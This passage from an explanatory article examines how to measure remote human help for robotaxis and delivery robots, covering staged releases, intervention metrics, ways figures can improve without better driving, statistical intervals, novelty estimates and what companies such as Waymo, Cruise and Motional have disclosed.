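Finally, the company releases the update to a few vehicles first and then to more. Within each city, it should choose those vehicles at random and compare them with the rest over the same weeks, so that school holidays and storms affect both groups alike. A staged release is much better at catching common faults than rare ones. If 5% of a fleet has the update and the whole fleet meets 3,000 school buses a week, the updated vehicles meet 150 a week and need 20 weeks to meet as many as the whole fleet does in one. Waymo took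 almost four weeks to spread its August release widely, and the first known violation came after that.

Every incident record also needs the vehicle's software version. On 20 November, Austin's lawyers complained of five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November announcing the fix. But the installation had finished only on 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had the new software yet.

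Temporary restrictions need separate records for a similar reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on cars that slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes, states that all affected cars had received an interim remedy. An interim remedy can protect people while engineers work on a full repair, but if it works by keeping cars away from the hazard, a drop in incidents is not evidence that the cars handle the hazard better.

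### What to count

No single number captures how much help a fleet needs.

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per 1,000 miles | Requests that vehicles make ÷ miles × 1,000 | Trouble that the vehicle does not detect |
| Interventions per 1,000 miles | Times a person overrides the software ÷ miles × 1,000 | Mistakes that nobody was watching for |
| Minutes of help per vehicle-hour | Operators' handling time ÷ hours that vehicles are in service | Operators' time between calls, and whether the help was right |
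| Share of trips needing help | Trips with at least one call or intervention ÷ all trips | Repeated calls in one trip, and driving between trips |
| Harm | Crashes, injuries, violations and minutes of blocked traffic, each ÷ miles | Near misses |

How much help vehicles seem to need can depend on the measure used. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, wrote that remote staff were assisting its robotaxis 2–4% of the time, according to Gizmodo. The company later added that a session typically occurred every four to five miles. At an assumed average speed of 10 mph, that distance takes 24 to 30 minutes, so each session would last roughly half a minute to just over a minute. If sessions come at random, on average every 4.5 miles, about half of all three-mile trips would include at least one, even though staff are assisting only 2–4% of the time.

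The number of remote sessions also differs from the number of times a vehicle was helped. The New York Times reported that Cruise's workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. According to Teslarati, Vogt objected that this figure measured how often the cars opened a session. Waymo made a similar point in 2026, saying that most of its cars' requests resolve themselves before an agent answers. A company should therefore report the number of requests, the number answered, and the number of answers that changed what the vehicle did. In his letter, Senator Markey asked the companies for the last of these as a proportion of all sessions.

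Harm belongs in the table because a fleet can call for less help while causing more trouble. Anyone can record harm, even when the vehicle doesn't call for help. By 16 August 2023 San Francisco's transport agency had processed reports from residents and city employees of 431 separate incidents with driverless Cruise cars, according to the City and County of San Francisco (2023). The incidents ranged from stops that blocked the street for hours to failures to give way to fire engines and buses. Nobody could have worked out that number from the share of time Cruise's staff spent helping. But reports from outsiders are incomplete. In October 2025 NHTSA was examining one publicised school-bus incident in Atlanta, and judged from Waymo's mileage that earlier ones were very likely.

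### Fewer calls without better driving

The easiest way to reduce calls is to make the trigger less sensitive. In the earlier example of 10,000 scenes, replacing the sensitive trigger with the strict one cuts calls from about 109 to 17 but raises missed scenes from 1 to 3. A chart of calls alone would show an 84% improvement. The drop in AnyTraverse's calls likewise doesn't show whether the system missed more scenes.

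A company can also delay each request by a few seconds. If vehicles would have resolved most of the problems on their own in that time, the number of recorded requests will fall sharply, but the driving and the operators' work won't change much.

Easier routes have a similar effect. Suppose vehicles make 10 calls per 1,000 miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs. A fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown averages 8.2. If it expands into the suburbs until only 40% of its driving is downtown, the average falls to 4.6, a drop of 44% with the same software. A company can correct for this by reporting each kind of area separately, or by applying the new rates to the old mix of driving. Waymo's letter to the senator describes internal figures by city and time of day, so the company has the data to do this.

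Empty driving can also distort the figures. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from state data, that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Suppose a hypothetical fleet makes 1,000 calls for help in 100,000 miles and 20,000 trips. If it drives another 50,000 miles empty and makes only 100 more calls, its calls per mile fall by 27%, but its calls per trip rise by 10%.

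An update can also change the kind of help that vehicles need. A robot fleet that needed ten remote drives of six minutes each now needs two such drives and 24 pieces of advice that take two minutes each. Teleoperation has fallen by 80%, which is a gain if the radio link is poor, but the operators still spend 60 minutes helping, and the number of calls has risen from 10 to 26.

A laxer trigger for calling for help is the hardest of these to detect, because the evidence is in driving that nobody reviewed. Reviewers can sample recordings in which the vehicle did not call and mark those where it should have. If only one scene in 10,000 is a missed call, a random sample would have to be very large. It makes more sense to sample heavily around cones, police, floodwater and school buses, then weight the results by how common such scenes are.

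### How many interventions make a trend

Even an honest count can mislead if it is small. The usual way to compare two periods is the rate ratio:

rate ratio = (later interventions ÷ later miles) ÷ (earlier interventions ÷ earlier miles)

A ratio of 1 means no change. For the 95% interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, multiply and divide the ratio by

exp(1.96 × √(1 ÷ earlier interventions + 1 ÷ later interventions))

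Suppose interventions fall from 50 to 30 over equal distances, a ratio of 0.6. The square root of 1/50 + 1/30 is 0.231, and e^(1.96 × 0.231) gives a factor of 1.57. Dividing and multiplying 0.6 by this factor gives a 95% interval of about 0.38 to 0.94. The vehicle very probably needs less help, though the true reduction could be from 6% to 62%.

If interventions fall from 5 to 3, the ratio is still 0.6, but the factor is now about 4.2, so the interval runs from 0.14 to 2.5. The true rate might have fallen by as much as 86% or risen by as much as 150%. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real fall of 40%, a tester needs about 80 interventions in the earlier period and 48 in the later one.

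Most field tests in the research literature fall well short of that. When the LaND robot repeated a stretch of sidewalk after more training, takeovers fell from about 13 to about 6. By this formula, the interval for the ratio of takeovers after training to before is 0.18 to 1.2, which includes 1, or no change. The drop is encouraging, but a single repeat can't rule out luck.

The formula also assumes that interventions are independent, but often they aren't, because one flooded junction or power cut can produce dozens. If the 50 and 30 interventions came in groups of four, the interval widens to 0.24–1.5 and the improvement is no longer clear. A tester can count groups instead of single interventions, or compare whole days.

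A lower call rate may not mean less work for the remote centre either. If a fleet makes 100 calls in 10,000 miles, then cuts its rate by 40% while tripling its mileage, it makes 180 calls in 30,000 miles, 80% more than before. To keep the total at 100, it would have to cut the rate by two thirds.

Waymo has been in a similar position. Its weekly mileage roughly doubled between October 2025 and February 2026, so its total requests stayed level only if requests per mile halved. Waymo claims in its letter that requests grow more slowly than miles, but the total could still have been growing. A larger centre can handle some growth without longer waits or a proportional increase in staff, so calls per mile may fall for years while the number of operators rises.

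### Situations that nobody has seen

Common problems give a developer plenty of examples. The question is how quickly a fleet runs out of new ones.

There is a neat way to estimate this, called the Good–Turing estimate after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose a company sorts every difficult situation in its logs into types. Then

chance that the next situation is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ situations logged

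If the log holds 1,000 situations and 120 types appear exactly once, the next situation has about a 12% chance of being a type not yet in the log. We can estimate this by treating a situation picked at random from the log as if it were the next one to happen. It would be new to the rest of the log only if its type appeared nowhere else, which is true of 120 of the 1,000 situations.

The estimate depends on how narrowly the company defines each type. "Road works" could be a single type, but a narrower type such as "road works at night with a worker waving a torch" may be seen only once. Each type should be narrow enough that the same response is right for every case in it. The estimate also assumes that the next month will be like the past, which stops being true when the vehicles move into a snowy city.

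How fast novelty falls depends on how common the rare types are. Suppose the frequency of a type falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common type is a hundredth as frequent as the most common:

frequency of type k = c ÷ k²

After n situations, the fleet has probably met the types with a frequency above 1 ÷ n, which are those up to about rank √(cn). The types beyond that rank together make up about

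c ÷ √(cn) = √(c ÷ n)

of all future situations. Novelty therefore falls with the square root of experience, and a tenfold reduction takes a hundredfold increase. A fuller calculation gives about 2.2% novelty after 1,000 difficult situations and 0.22% after 100,000.

We have assumed that frequency falls with the square of rank, and a builder should check this against real logs before relying on it. If frequency fell with the cube of rank, about 32 times the experience would be enough, while a power of 1.5 would require a thousand times. If the software needs about ten examples of a type of situation before it can cope, instead of one, the share of situations it can't handle is roughly three times as large at every stage.

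This arithmetic implies that gains will be rapid at first and slower later. Motional's record fits the first part. Static obstacles once dominated its calls, but they were a common and fairly uniform problem, and they now account for only a small share. The remaining calls will probably be more varied. Large fleets have an advantage, since a robotaxi company driving four million miles a week gains experience far faster than an army with a few dozen robots in an unfamiliar town.

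The usual reply is that modern software does not learn each type of situation separately. A general model trained on huge collections of pictures and text may respond sensibly to a situation that no vehicle in the fleet has met, because its training data covered the things involved. If 2% of situations are new and the model handles nine out of ten of those, only 0.2% still require help. Getting the same reduction from driving alone would take a hundred times as much driving, so the reply deserves to be taken seriously.

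Some of the evidence comes from research robots that succeeded in unfamiliar surroundings, such as Triest and colleagues' vehicle, which encountered unfamiliar traffic cones, Zhang and colleagues' robot on its two-kilometre mission, and AnyTraverse, which mapped off-road ground without any terrain training. Each covers only a few objects or places, and they don't yet show how often a general model gets new situations right. A developer can measure that by leaving a whole type of situation out of training, such as every flood or every level crossing, and then testing the model on it.

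New situations are also only part of the problem. Waymo's cars have made mistakes with school buses and traffic cones, which are familiar to them. A general model might reduce those errors too, but it would need to get familiar scenes right almost every time, and to recognise the new situations it can't handle and call for help.

### What the fleets have published

When the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its report on 31 March 2026, all seven companies had refused to tell it how often remote staff help their vehicles. Interiano, writing for Aurora, said only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that its rate changes constantly as the technology improves, and that companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead. Tesla did not address the question in its letter. Waymo called the raw count immaterial to judging its software.

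May Mobility has a point, because Cruise's figures look very different depending on what counts as a session. But a regulator could easily fix this by defining an answered call and a minute of help, and requiring every company to use the same definitions. California already has most of the denominators. Hubbard reports that, according to state data, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, its busiest month so far, but the number of those rides that needed help from a person is missing.

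Motional comes closest to the Army researchers' original claim. In its letter, Motional says that path plans reviewed by its agents can become training data "intended to reduce the need for assistance over time", with the lessons shared across the fleet. Motional does not say how much agents' plans contributed to the falling share of static obstacles.

Cruise's 2023 figures are more specific than anything the seven companies gave the senator, but they cover only one moment in a service that has since closed. Vogt thought 2–4% was low enough that reducing it much further would gain little, especially since it is useful to have people review some situations. A company that thinks this way may choose to stop reducing help well before its software reaches its limit, because another month of engineering costs more than the operators do.

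Delivery robots have no better public record. Serve Robotics (2026) announced that it had deployed its 2,000th robot in December 2025 and was completing 99.8% of deliveries. A delivery counts as completed even if a person steered the robot across every junction. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* notes that the company's public record gives no intervention rate, so we can't tell how many of those deliveries needed an operator or whether that number is falling.
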